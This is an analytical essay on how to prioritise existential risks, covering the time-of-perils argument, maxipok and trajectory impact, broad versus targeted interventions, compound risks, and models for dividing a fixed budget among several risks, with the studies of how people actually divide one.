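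gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × S

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than fv. Any astronomical value has to come from the second, which is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by what safety is worth. With a risk of 20 per cent during the dangerous period, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk has these values:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
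|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

So the reply works only if the danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of death, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should put a lot of effort into surviving the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

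The formula also shows when believing that present risk is high strengthens the case for concentration. The second term is largest when r equals 1/N. If the danger lasts ten centuries, the work becomes less valuable as risk rises above 10 per cent per century. If the danger ends within this century, N is 1 and the gain simplifies to frv/s, so doubling the risk doubles the value of reducing it. People who expect the decisive moment within a few years can therefore answer Thorstad better than those who expect centuries of danger, if they can explain why safety would follow.

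Thorstad finds the usual explanations weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord mentions greater unity as one virtue it might acquire. But India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so merging either into a single world actor would multiply the number of people it protects by less than seven, far less than the argument needs.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers another explanation. In his economic model, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As societies grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they shift labour and research towards safety, and risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risks that worry people most, such as engineered pandemics and AI, come from new technology rather than consumption. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technology that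 deflects asteroids from the Earth could also steer one towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, which they have little incentive to do when safety benefits everyone.

Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from natural causes over the next century at only one in ten thousand. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably reach people on Mars too.

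Thorstad sets aside, as too large for his paper, the explanation that matters most to people who concentrate on AI, which is that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period. It might do this, for example, by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. If so, getting AI right would also protect against the other risks. However, 80,000 Hours lists extreme concentration of power among the existential dangers of AI, so such an authority would have to avoid becoming one of those dangers itself.

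### Which options each argument removes

Maxipok, if people accept it, narrows the agenda to existential threats but no further, and the time-of-perils reply does the same. Humanity has to survive every danger of the period, and r is the total risk from all of them, so a given reduction in r is worth the same whichever threat it comes from. Thorstad's objection, if it succeeds, widens the agenda again to include poverty and disease, but it doesn't affect how many responses anyone should examine.

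Narrowing to a single threat makes sense only if options differ greatly in value. The top threat must be well ahead of the second at the margin, and stay ahead as more people work on it and returns diminish. Even then, the search for priorities can stay broad. When a critic wrote that 80,000 Hours was in effect treating the analysis as finished, Koehler replied that it wasn't. Bowerman had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including coups, the welfare of digital minds and systems that pursue their own goals. Koehler accepted, though, that shorter timelines leave less time for debate.

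Only the harm from delay supports examining fewer responses or committing to a few of them early. Jurkovic (2026) narrows the options in this way in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Jurkovic expects superintelligence around early 2028 and urges most people in AI safety without technical skills to drop any plan that won't produce results within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic wants them instead to lobby AI companies, the state of California or, after a serious incident, the federal government for a pause or a drastic slowdown. Some researchers would still work on how to align and control AI, in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

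## The case for keeping many threats and responses in view

People who favour considering many threats and responses can agree that time is short and that an existential catastrophe would be terrible. But they doubt that anyone can tell in advance which threat, and which few responses, will matter most. Some also think that avoiding catastrophe is only part of the task, or that catastrophes seldom have a single cause.

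### Paths and steps

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) distinguishes between targeted and broad attempts to influence the future. A targeted attempt aims at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. A broad one, such as better education for talented young people, relies on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between.

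The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* entry points out that this distinction mixes the number of causal paths through which an action could help with the number of causal steps between the action and its effect. A bed net saves lives through only one path, stopping mosquito bites, and in few steps: somebody distributes the net, somebody hangs it up, and it protects the sleeper. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk through countless paths, each with many steps. Some effective altruists therefore use "broad" and "narrow" for the number of paths, and "indirect" and "direct" for the number of steps.

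A near deadline counts against long causal chains, because each step takes time, but it doesn't count against having many paths. Paying for a student to train in virology, in the hope that she will one day develop a vaccine against one family of viruses, is narrow and slow. Rules that protect whistleblowers at AI companies could help outsiders learn early about several different dangers, and a company could adopt them within months. This argument gives somebody who expects a catastrophe in five years a reason to drop the scholarship, but not the whistleblower rules.

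### The altruist of 1800

The usual argument for broad work comes from history. Beckstead imagines a man in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to make the best use of long-distance communication. Drafting designs would be pointless, because he knows almost nothing about how a telephone might work. He would do better to help later generations become able to invent it, by teaching or by resisting political and religious threats to science.

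Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, makes a similar argument about an altruist in 1800, who would have known nothing of game theory or most of modern economics and biology. If he had tried to pick the one issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly have chosen wrongly, but he might have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection and cooperative institutions would be valuable. The writer Gwern Branwen gives the example of somebody in England in 1500 who decides that preventing the end of humanity is the most important task possible and spends his life researching the Devil and the Apocalypse.

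According to Buhler's (2025) *A summary of Tomasik's Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik thinks people cannot simply assume that unforeseen effects will cancel out. He concludes that they should favour actions that seem likely to do good across many scenarios. He also thinks the apparently vast gaps between charities look smaller once people consider indirect effects, which would weaken the case for concentration.

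These cases are imaginary, and their inventors knew how history turned out. The cases don't show how broad and targeted efforts have fared in practice, and they leave out the schools and peace societies that achieved nothing lasting. They also concern predictions over centuries. Tomasik doubts our foresight when choosing a specific focus "more than a few decades out", so someone who expects the decisive moment within five years could accept his argument and still focus narrowly.

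Toby Ord has two replies, which the EA Forum entry summarises. One is that most existential risk now comes from technologies developed only since about the middle of the twentieth century. An altruist in 1800 had no nuclear arsenals to worry about, whereas people today can name the dangerous technologies and work on them directly. This argument is convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for AI, where people can identify the technology but disagree about whether the main danger is loss of control, dictatorship or something else.

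Ord's other reply is that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. On the logarithmic model of diminishing returns, a dollar for broad work would do as much good as a dollar for targeted work only if the product of importance and tractability were tens of thousands of times greater for broad work. But that total presumably includes much of the world's spending on things like education and science, and a particular broad project, such as whistleblower protection in AI companies, may be as neglected as any targeted one.

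Broad work may also do harm. Beckstead illustrates this with a rough calculation about speeding up progress. Suppose that over the next century there is a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers, a 1 per cent chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that this causes extinction. If humanity got through the dangerous period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war might fall by a hundredth. Multiplying the four figures gives a reduction in extinction risk of one in 100 million. If civilisation could expect to last ten billion years, that reduction adds 100 years on average. But Beckstead admits that somebody else could do a similar sum and find a loss of 100 years, because faster progress can also bring dangerous technologies sooner. In 2013 he thought nobody knew whether the best ways to shape the future were broad or targeted.

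### Futures between worthless and ideal

Beckstead also objected to treating existential risk as the only thing that matters for the far future. Slightly better moral values or political institutions might make the whole future a thousandth better without preventing any catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe would be worth more, but a small, lasting improvement might be much easier to achieve.

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, develop this into a full argument against maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Let P be the chance of avoiding one and K the average value of the future if humanity does. With a subscript 0 for doing nothing and 1 for taking some action, and counting a catastrophe as worth zero, the value of the action is

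gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact. Somebody following maxipok looks only at the first.

In the main example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make every later period 5 per cent worse. If K₀ is 1, the existential impact is 0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05, for a net loss of 0.04. A follower of maxipok would still support the world government.

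The world government would be the better choice if the bioweapons carried more than a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

Trajectory impact would hardly matter if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and no action could produce one in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. They accept that, with a few harmless further assumptions, it would justify maxipok, since the only way to do much good would be to make the valuable kind of future more likely. They then examine the reasons for believing it.

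Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi consider a single immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid moral arguments in case they changed his mind. A related hope is that people will become so rich that they run out of selfish uses for their money and spend the rest on doing good. But some selfish desires, such as collecting ever more of something, have no natural limit, and people with unselfish aims may be mistaken about what is good. They could, for example, spend their share of the universe on temples to a favoured god.

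Another defence of Dichotomy supposes that value has an upper limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a society of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, and agree that common sense would rate it fairly close to the best possible. If so, most futures in which humanity survives might come close to the limit. However, it is hard to believe that badness has a limit too, because a future full of suffering seems much worse with ten times as many victims. Futures would then range from very good to unimaginably bad instead of falling into two groups, and preventing extinction might even be harmful on average.

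The best use of resources might also be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, which would make a future without it nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, but in MacAskill and Assadi's straw polls, most people wouldn't accept a 50 per cent chance of death in exchange for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences.

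They have two more general objections. The first is that different groups may end up controlling different parts of space. If a quarter of all resources went to groups that used them in the best way, the future would achieve at least a quarter of its potential, and raising that share to 26 per cent would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. The second is that people should be uncertain whether Dichotomy is true. Averaging a distribution that has two separate peaks with one that does not have them usually leaves plenty of probability in the middle. They admit that this second argument is too quick, because the stakes might be much higher if Dichotomy were true. The first objection is harder to answer, since it holds even if the best uses of resources are thousands of times better than the others.

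None of this shows that existential risk should stop being the top priority. MacAskill and Assadi still consider it important, and rejecting Dichotomy doesn't establish how much one more person could achieve by other means.

### What could become permanent

A defender of maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue instead that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord explains that the effects of preventing such a catastrophe wouldn't fade, because it could happen in our time, humanity couldn't recover from it, and people could prevent it by acting together. But he thinks there are other ways to shape the long term, such as permanently speeding up progress.

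MacAskill and Assadi point out that this defence, taken strictly, supports a narrower principle than maxipok. If nothing short of the end of civilisation makes a lasting difference, then a world dictatorship doesn't either. Even an AI that killed every human might continue a civilisation of its own, so keeping AI under human control would no longer be a priority.

They also think it reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction, that some values, institutions or distribution of power will become effectively permanent this century. AI that enforces a constitution could bring this about. A human regime changes as its members die and their successors drift from the original aims, but an AI system could copy itself exactly, store backups and check its current goals against them. Space settlement could also have this effect. The distances between stars might let a group defend its star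 system against a much stronger attacker, so the first division of territory could last indefinitely.

Earlier events could decide who is in charge when such technology arrives. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and AGI might arrive during that time and make his rule permanent. MacAskill and Assadi therefore worry about several questions, including what goals the first human-level AI systems have, what legal rights digital beings receive, who may claim resources in space, and whether today's most powerful countries remain democratic.

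People could try to delay each decision or improve its result. They might temporarily ban space settlement, or write major treaties that expire unless governments renew them. They might also spread power over AGI among several countries and companies, and encourage wide moral debate before anything becomes permanent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that altruists should broaden their focus from existential risks to "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent.

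In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse had already used the same urgency to argue for a longer list of challenges. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of progress once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI. If it brought many new technologies and decisions at once, a short timeline for AI would mean a short timeline for all of them, so anyone who expected AI to advance that soon would have more to prepare for. Urgency, usually treated as a reason to narrow the agenda, would then be a reason to widen it, but only to problems that couldn't safely wait until after the explosion.

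In *How to Make the Future Better*, a later essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill lists actions in the same spirit, including preventing autocracy after AGI, working out what rights AI systems should have, preventing disasters too small to cause extinction, and using AI to improve human decisions. Almost everything on the list concerns AI or what might follow from it, so the agenda is much wider than AI takeover but isn't a return to all good causes. An organisation that concentrates on AI, as 80,000 Hours does, could adopt most of it without changing its declared focus.

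### The 2026 debate on extinction

By 2026 many longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, had already widened their agenda in this way. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, was uneasy about the change. She thought it extremely hard to predict how any action would affect the world in trillions of years, because most effects fade, often within a few years. She saw human extinction as the clear exception.

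Hutchinson found three changes in the world that might justify paying more attention to outcomes other than extinction, especially a small group gaining extreme power through AI. AI systems had turned out to understand human goals fairly well, which made alien aims less likely. Progress in AI was steady and moderately fast, so ambitious people might have time to plan how to control superintelligence while governments didn't have time to respond. And the US federal government had become unusually hostile to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers. But she also suspected that the shift in attention had social causes. For example, many people who find extinction implausible worry about concentrated power, so campaigners have an incentive to talk about it. She was inclined to give threats other than extinction somewhat more weight than before, but still worried that she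 was following fashion.

MacAskill replied that very few events could stop life that began on Earth from ever spreading to the stars. He put the chance of such an event by 2100 below 1 per cent, because an AI that took power would itself spread into space, and because another intelligent species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed every human. By contrast, he thought it more than 50 per cent likely that some event by 2100 would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. He accepted that the figure would be lower for predictable effects.

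Other participants challenged MacAskill's estimates. One asked whether he had allowed for technologies that people might invent in the next 75 years. Another thought extinction was the most likely result if AI took power from humanity. MacAskill thought that even then the human species had perhaps an 80 per cent or greater chance of surviving past 2100, because keeping some humans alive would take a tiny share of the solar system's resources, and a few AI systems with a slight wish to do so would be enough.

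MacAskill's argument is a stronger objection to focusing on extinction than to focusing on existential risk. An AI takeover that left a small human population alive would probably still be an existential catastrophe, as would most permanent world dictatorships. Someone could therefore accept most of his argument, add dictatorship to the list of threats, and continue to follow maxipok.

Ben Millwood made a better argument for going further. People who expect the time of perils to end often argue that settling space would prevent any single disaster from wiping out humanity. But if settlement protects humanity, it might also protect the ideas and social structures that settlers take with them. Millwood still thought it reasonable to believe that survival would last and other changes wouldn't, but anyone who believes this needs a reason for treating the two differently.

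Hutchinson noted that the dispute often makes no practical difference. For example, a pause in AI development would give people time to prepare for both extinction and dictatorship. The dispute matters more for someone choosing between defending against AI-assisted pandemics and preventing a coup.

### Failures that combine

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) objects to assessing threats one at a time. Existential risk researchers tend to take a short list of hazards, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and ask whether each could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future. Cremer and Kemp think this favours speculative threats. Nobody can yet rule out a story in which AI kills everyone, whereas the large body of evidence on climate change limits what people can claim about it.

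They recommend methods from climate science and disaster research, which divide risk into four parts. The hazard is the damaging event, exposure is who and what lies in its way, vulnerability is how easily it harms them, and response risk is the harm people do while trying to deal with it. They worry particularly about governments that use emergencies to take more power. A moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it struck critical infrastructure that was already fragile, but someone looking only for eruptions large enough to threaten humanity would overlook it.

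A clear example of a combined failure begins with a response to climate change. Governments could cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere, which doesn't look like a global catastrophe in itself. If a nuclear war, solar flare or volcanic eruption then stopped the injections for a long time, the warming they had been masking would arrive quickly, and survivors of the first disaster would have to cope with a second.

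A list of separate threats can miss the risk that they pose in combination. Suppose that two failures each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next decade, and that humanity would survive either alone but not both. Somebody who assessed them separately would record no existential risk from either. But the chance of both is 1 per cent if they are independent, and 5 per cent if the first failure makes the second 50 per cent likely.

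Cremer and Kemp show that such combinations are possible, but don't estimate how much of the total risk comes from them. Checking every combination could also take a very long time, since ten threats can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A more practical method is to look for weaknesses that many combinations share, and Cremer and Kemp stress the importance of finding common drivers of risk. A food supply that could survive a year without a harvest might help after a nuclear war, a large eruption or an asteroid impact.

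They also want people to consider more responses. They think influential writers on existential risk too readily assume that nobody can stop dangerous technologies from being developed, and so neglect bans and moratoriums. They criticise Ord for recommending research on safe AGI rather than a delay or democratic control. As evidence that restraint is possible, they cite military weather modification, which the United States tried in the Vietnam War and which a 1976 convention seems to have curtailed. The complaint is weaker now than in 2021, because Jurkovic wants campaigners to concentrate on a pause and MacAskill includes slowing the intelligence explosion among his proposals. Choosing between responses is still difficult, as a reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* pointed out. Slowing AI might prevent a disaster, or it might let somebody less careful build a dangerous system first.

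Because so much depends on judgement, Cremer and Kemp call for several methods of assessment and a wider range of people to apply them. They would put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens and recruit researchers with different values and training. They cite theoretical and computational work by Hong and Page in which diverse groups solved problems more accurately than less diverse groups of individually better problem-solvers. Such models are limited evidence about forecasting extinction. An assembly also takes time to organise, which is a serious drawback if a response has to begin within months.

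### Whether a long list sets priorities

An obvious reply is that a list that includes everything sets no priorities. Advocates of almost any cause can claim that it has some influence on values or institutions, and nobody can measure whether an event changes the value of the future by 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. If the hypothetical team of ten took on nine areas instead of three, a full search would take nine years, but the team has funding for only five.

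People who want longer lists still rank what is on them. In February 2026, MacAskill asked participants at the Existential Security Summit where they would place one highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Concentration of human power through AI came first out of nine areas, and misaligned, power-seeking AI came second. Biological risk came fifth and the governance of space last. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not representative, so the order means little. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold to keep attention away from highly improbable threats.

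A group can also consider many threats and then choose very few. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* describes how comparing many problems led the charity to AI, "though not the risks people most often discuss". At this stage, the two positions differ on how far ahead the leading option is. Greaves and Tarsney describe an expansive view on which there are many ways to improve the far future, and will be for decades, even after substantial investment in the best of them. They reach no firm conclusion about whether it is correct.

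The neglect of less familiar threats may be a reason to work on them. In the forum debate, MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and people in AI safety devote ten to a hundred times more money and labour to AI safety than to preventing extreme concentrations of human power through AI. If the true figure is ten, the logarithmic model implies that a newcomer would do as much good working on concentration of power as on AI safety, even if the product of its importance and tractability were only a tenth as large. Ord uses the same reasoning to prefer targeted work to broad work, but here it supports adding a threat to the agenda.

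## How to divide a fixed budget among several risks

The best way to divide a budget among several risks depends on how the risks combine, how much difference money makes to each, and the size of the budget. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) derive the best division under simple assumptions and then test whether people can find it.

### Why survival is a product

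Humanity has to survive every existential risk, because any one of them could end or ruin its future. If the risks are independent, meaning that one catastrophe doesn't change the likelihood of another, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. For example, with a 0.5 chance of surviving one risk and a 0.6 chance of surviving another, the chance of surviving both is 0.3.

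The chance of surviving every risk falls quickly as the number of risks grows. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) starts from complete ignorance, treating every survival rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for each threat. The average rate is then one half, and the chance of surviving N threats is 1 in 2^N. For ten threats, that is less than one in a thousand. We know more than this about asteroids, but the calculation illustrates how several moderate risks can combine into a severe one.

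Because the chances multiply, a small improvement can be worth more than a large one. Elga and colleagues imagine that humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 per cent to 9 gives an overall chance of 3.6 per cent (0.09 × 0.40). Raising the 40 per cent to 80 gives only 3.2 per cent (0.04 × 0.80), although it adds forty percentage points instead of five. The smaller improvement helps more because it is proportionally larger, since 9 is more than double 4 and 80 is exactly double 40.

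This effect is strong only when survival chances are low. Raising the chance of survival from 97 to 98 per cent is a relative increase of 1.03 per cent, and raising it from 99 to 100 per cent is a relative increase of 1.01 per cent. Someone who puts every risk at a few per cent can therefore compare projects by percentage points with very little error.

### The allocation rule

In the model, each risk has a baseline survival chance, s, and a responsiveness, a, which is how much one unit of money adds to that chance. Spending v on a risk raises the chance of surviving it to s + av. Returns are linear, so the last dollar does as much as the first, and even the whole budget can't remove any risk completely. The funder has to divide a budget T so as to make this product as large as possible:

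(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

One more unit of money adds a to a risk's survival chance. As a proportion of the chance already reached, the increase is

a / (s + av) = 1 / (s/a + v)

So the next unit of the budget should go to the risk with the lowest s/a + v, which Elga and colleagues call the risk's "complacency". Before any spending, this equals s/a, the notional cost of doubling the survival chance. The ratio is low if survival is unlikely, money is effective, or both.

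Each unit spent on a risk raises its ratio by one. The funder should therefore start with the lowest ratio and spend on that risk until it draws level with the next lowest, then fund both equally until they draw level with a third, and continue until the money runs out. If k risks receive money, each gets

v = T/k + (average starting ratio of the k risks − its own starting ratio)

### Two risks and two budgets

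Suppose risk A has a survival chance of 0.5 and a responsiveness of 0.4, so its ratio is 1.25. Risk B has a survival chance of 0.6 and a responsiveness of 0.3, so its ratio is 2.0.

With a budget of 1, the first 0.75 goes to A and raises its ratio to 2.0. The remaining 0.25 is divided equally, for a total of 0.875 on A and 0.125 on B. The probability that humanity survives both is then 0.85 × 0.6375, or about 0.542. Both ratios finish at 2.125, so a third risk with a ratio of 2.2 would get nothing.

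Putting everything on A gives 0.540, almost as good as the best split, while an even split gives 0.525. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best split, and the even split is three times as far away as full concentration, so it loses nine times as much. In this example, a funder who can't work out the exact division should give everything to A rather than half to each.

With a budget of 0.5, A's ratio rises only to 1.75, which is still below B's. A therefore gets the whole budget, and the chance of survival is 0.42, compared with 0.405 for an even split.

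With two risks, then, it is worth spreading only if the ratios differ by less than the budget. A deadline that reduces the total work people can do favours concentration. A team that could do one unit of work in four years, and learns that it has only two, should drop B. This assumes that the deadline leaves A as easy to reduce as before. If the best measures against A took too long and its responsiveness fell to 0.2, its ratio would be 2.5 and B would come first. (How effort should vary with the date of a threat is a larger question.)

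The rule favours concentration even more strongly for the hypothetical team of ten. One extra person adds 0.00001 to the 0.97 chance of surviving the pandemic, so the ratio is 97,000 people, compared with 122,500 for nuclear war. The team would need more than 25,000 members before the rule favoured dividing them. Under linear returns, the fact that survival probabilities multiply is almost never enough to justify spreading a small budget over risks of a few per cent.

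High risk from elsewhere doesn't change the division either. Suppose humanity also faces a catastrophe that nobody can influence and has a 50 per cent chance of surviving it. That halves the overall chance of survival for every split, so the best split between A and B stays the same. But it also halves what the money achieves, from 0.242 to 0.121. This is a simple case of Thorstad's objection about high risk, which he also made in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). A pessimist can therefore have good reason to fund A before B and still doubt that either is a better use of money than curing disease.

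The model assumes a fixed budget. In *Averting catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue that when society can choose how much to spend, it can't judge catastrophes one at a time. Even if averting each catastrophe alone would be worth the cost, averting all of them might not be.

### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues asked American adults, recruited online, to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk and to divide its $100 million budget among three independent disasters. The instructions gave the probability of each disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. The researchers wrote 120 problems whose best answers covered the full range from spending everything on one risk to splitting the money equally among all three, and gave each person six. Of 1,199 recruits, 783 finished and passed an attention check.

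Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured spread with entropy, which is 0 when one risk gets everything and about 1.10 when all three get the same. Mean entropy was 0.83 for the best answers and 1.03 for the participants' answers. Some of the gap may come from averaging, because the researchers seem to have compared problems using the average answer to each. If half the participants put everything on A and half put everything on B, the average looks like an even split between the two. The figure of 0.83 also depends on which problems the researchers chose, so the gap doesn't measure how far real funders over-diversify.

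Participants rightly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but they responded weakly to low survival chances. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple model in which people weigh survival chance and responsiveness to money separately. Participants' answers gave weights of 0.97 for survival chance and 2.39 for responsiveness, while the best answers gave 3.63 and 2.98. Participants therefore gave responsiveness about four-fifths of the weight it has in the best answers, and survival chance only about a quarter.

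The second half of the paper tests whether the wording caused the mistakes. One new group, with 797 people after exclusions, read about the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another, with 492, also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance. For the two risks above, the factors would be 1.8 for A and 1.5 for B, so a participant could have ranked the risks correctly by comparing the factors. The new groups brought the total to 2,072 people. Neither wording improved the answers, which correlated strongly with those in the first experiment, at 0.83 and 0.90. The fitted weight on survival chance was lower still, at 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying factors also seem to have confused people, since 59 per cent of the group that saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

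Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk. For the two risks above, a director would compare a 24-percentage-point reduction from spending the whole budget on A with a 22.5-point reduction from an even split, without having to combine the risks herself. They didn't test this advice. Their participants were members of the public with no money at stake, so policymakers might do better than they did.

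### The opposite mistake

In nine earlier experiments with 3,653 participants, Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022, *The Worst-First Heuristic*) found that people made nearly the reverse error and cared too much about the worst risk. Most of the experiments involved a prize that depended on two independent requirements. If one requirement has a 20 per cent chance of being met and the other has a 40 per cent chance, adding 15 percentage points to the weaker is worth as much as adding 30 to the stronger, because either raises the overall chance to 14 per cent.

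In one experiment, participants could improve their odds by typing "ab" over and over. Although the gain was the same, they agreed to do so 59 per cent of the time when it would improve the weaker requirement and 49 per cent when it would improve the stronger. In a second experiment, improving the stronger requirement was the better choice, but people still worked less often for it. Lewis and colleagues also gave 67 managers a story about a company that had two months to finish the sensors and navigation software for a self-driving car. The managers could help either team, with equal benefit, and 87 per cent helped the one less likely to finish. The researchers warn that policymakers with the same habit might neglect threats that look less severe but are easier to reduce.

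Differences in the task and the sample may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Elga's participants could divide their money, and people who can do so often give similar amounts to every option. Lewis's participants mostly had to accept or choose a single improvement, which may have drawn their attention to the biggest obstacle. Lewis and colleagues also excluded many inattentive people, who often showed the opposite tendency. If the difference in the task is the main reason, a foundation dividing grants is likely to spread them too evenly, while a person choosing one cause is likely to give too much weight to how bad the problem looks.

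One of the nine experiments gives some support to showing complete plans. When participants chose which requirement to improve, 64 per cent chose the weaker one. When they chose between two finished lotteries with the odds those improvements would have produced, they split 50–50. In another experiment, Lewis and colleagues displayed the overall chance next to each improvement, but this didn't remove the bias.

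### Diminishing returns

Linear returns are the model's least realistic assumption, as Elga and colleagues acknowledge. To see what diminishing returns would change, suppose that spending v on risk A adds 0.4 × √v to the chance of surviving it, and spending v on risk B adds 0.3 × √v. Spending the whole budget of 1 on either risk still achieves as much as before, but spending half of it now achieves about 71 per cent of that.

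| Share of budget on A | Survival with linear returns | Survival with square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| 87.5% | 0.542 | 0.617 |
| 62% | 0.534 | 0.640 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.636 |

The best share for A falls from 87.5 to about 62 per cent, and full concentration, which was nearly harmless before, becomes the worst choice in the table. The effect of a deadline also nearly disappears, since halving the budget raises A's best share only to about 64 per cent.

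A square-root model exaggerates the case for spreading, however, because it implies that the first dollar spent on each risk is enormously productive. That might be true of a threat that nobody has worked on. When hundreds of people are already working on a threat, returns are close to linear over the range that a small team can affect. On the logarithmic model, pandemic work would have to gain about 75 people before the next person could do as much good on nuclear war. A foundation that could hire 500 people should therefore fund both, but the hypothetical team of ten should all work on pandemics.

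Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, reach a similar conclusion about the responses to a single risk. To cause extinction, a threat has to get past three layers of defence: prevention, the response that stops it from spreading across the world, and the resilience of the survivors. The probability of extinction is the product of the three layers' probabilities of failure, so halving any one of them halves the probability of extinction. Strengthening a layer that is almost certain to fail may be a poor use of money. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, probably little can be done to keep the damage from becoming global, and money would do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

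When all three layers have a decent chance of working, diminishing returns favour funding all of them, but only if the total budget is relatively large. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open how to divide money between different risks.

Some projects have increasing returns instead. If a vaccine programme achieves nothing until it has spent 60% of the budget, a funder who splits the money evenly between it and another project wastes half the budget. High fixed costs are therefore a reason to concentrate funding on fewer projects, especially when a deadline has reduced the money available.

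### Risks that are linked

Existential risks are unlikely to be fully independent, since some of them share causes, such as bad relations between great powers.

In an extreme case, a single source of strain tests every defence at once, and humanity survives only if the weakest one holds. The chance of surviving both A and B is then the lower of the two chances, initially 0.5. The best plan for a budget of 1 is to spend 57 per cent on A and 43 per cent on B, which raises both chances to 0.73. Shared causes therefore favour spreading the budget, since spending it all on A gives a survival chance of only 0.60, with B as the weak point.

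When risks share causes, work on those causes can also be better than work on a single risk. If A and B are independent, the first dollar spent on A raises the overall chance of survival at a proportional rate of 0.8 (0.4 / 0.5), and the first dollar spent on B raises it at a rate of 0.5 (0.3 / 0.6). A project as effective against each risk as specialised work would raise it at the sum of these rates, 1.3. A project that helps against both is therefore better than specialised work on A if it is more than about 62 per cent (0.8 / 1.3) as effective against each risk as a specialised project. That standard is demanding for general education but perhaps realistic for a treaty that reduces tension between nuclear powers.

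Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken many defences without threatening extinction themselves. They illustrate this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to this one, and the congestion blocked the separate route that normally kept taxiing planes off the runway.

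Other risks can't happen at the same time, such as a permanent human dictatorship and an AI takeover. If A and B were mutually exclusive, the chance of avoiding both would be 1 − 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1, and each unit of money would raise it by 0.4 if spent on A and 0.3 if spent on B. Because the chances now add instead of multiplying, the whole budget should go to A. This holds only if preventing one disaster doesn't make the other more likely, but a world that has avoided an AI takeover could still fall to a dictator.

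### Uncertain numbers

Nobody knows s or a for any major existential risk, but in this model that uncertainty alone doesn't justify hedging across several risks. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so only the averages matter. If A's responsiveness is equally likely to be 0.32 or 0.48, the average is still 0.4, and the best split is still 0.875 and 0.125.

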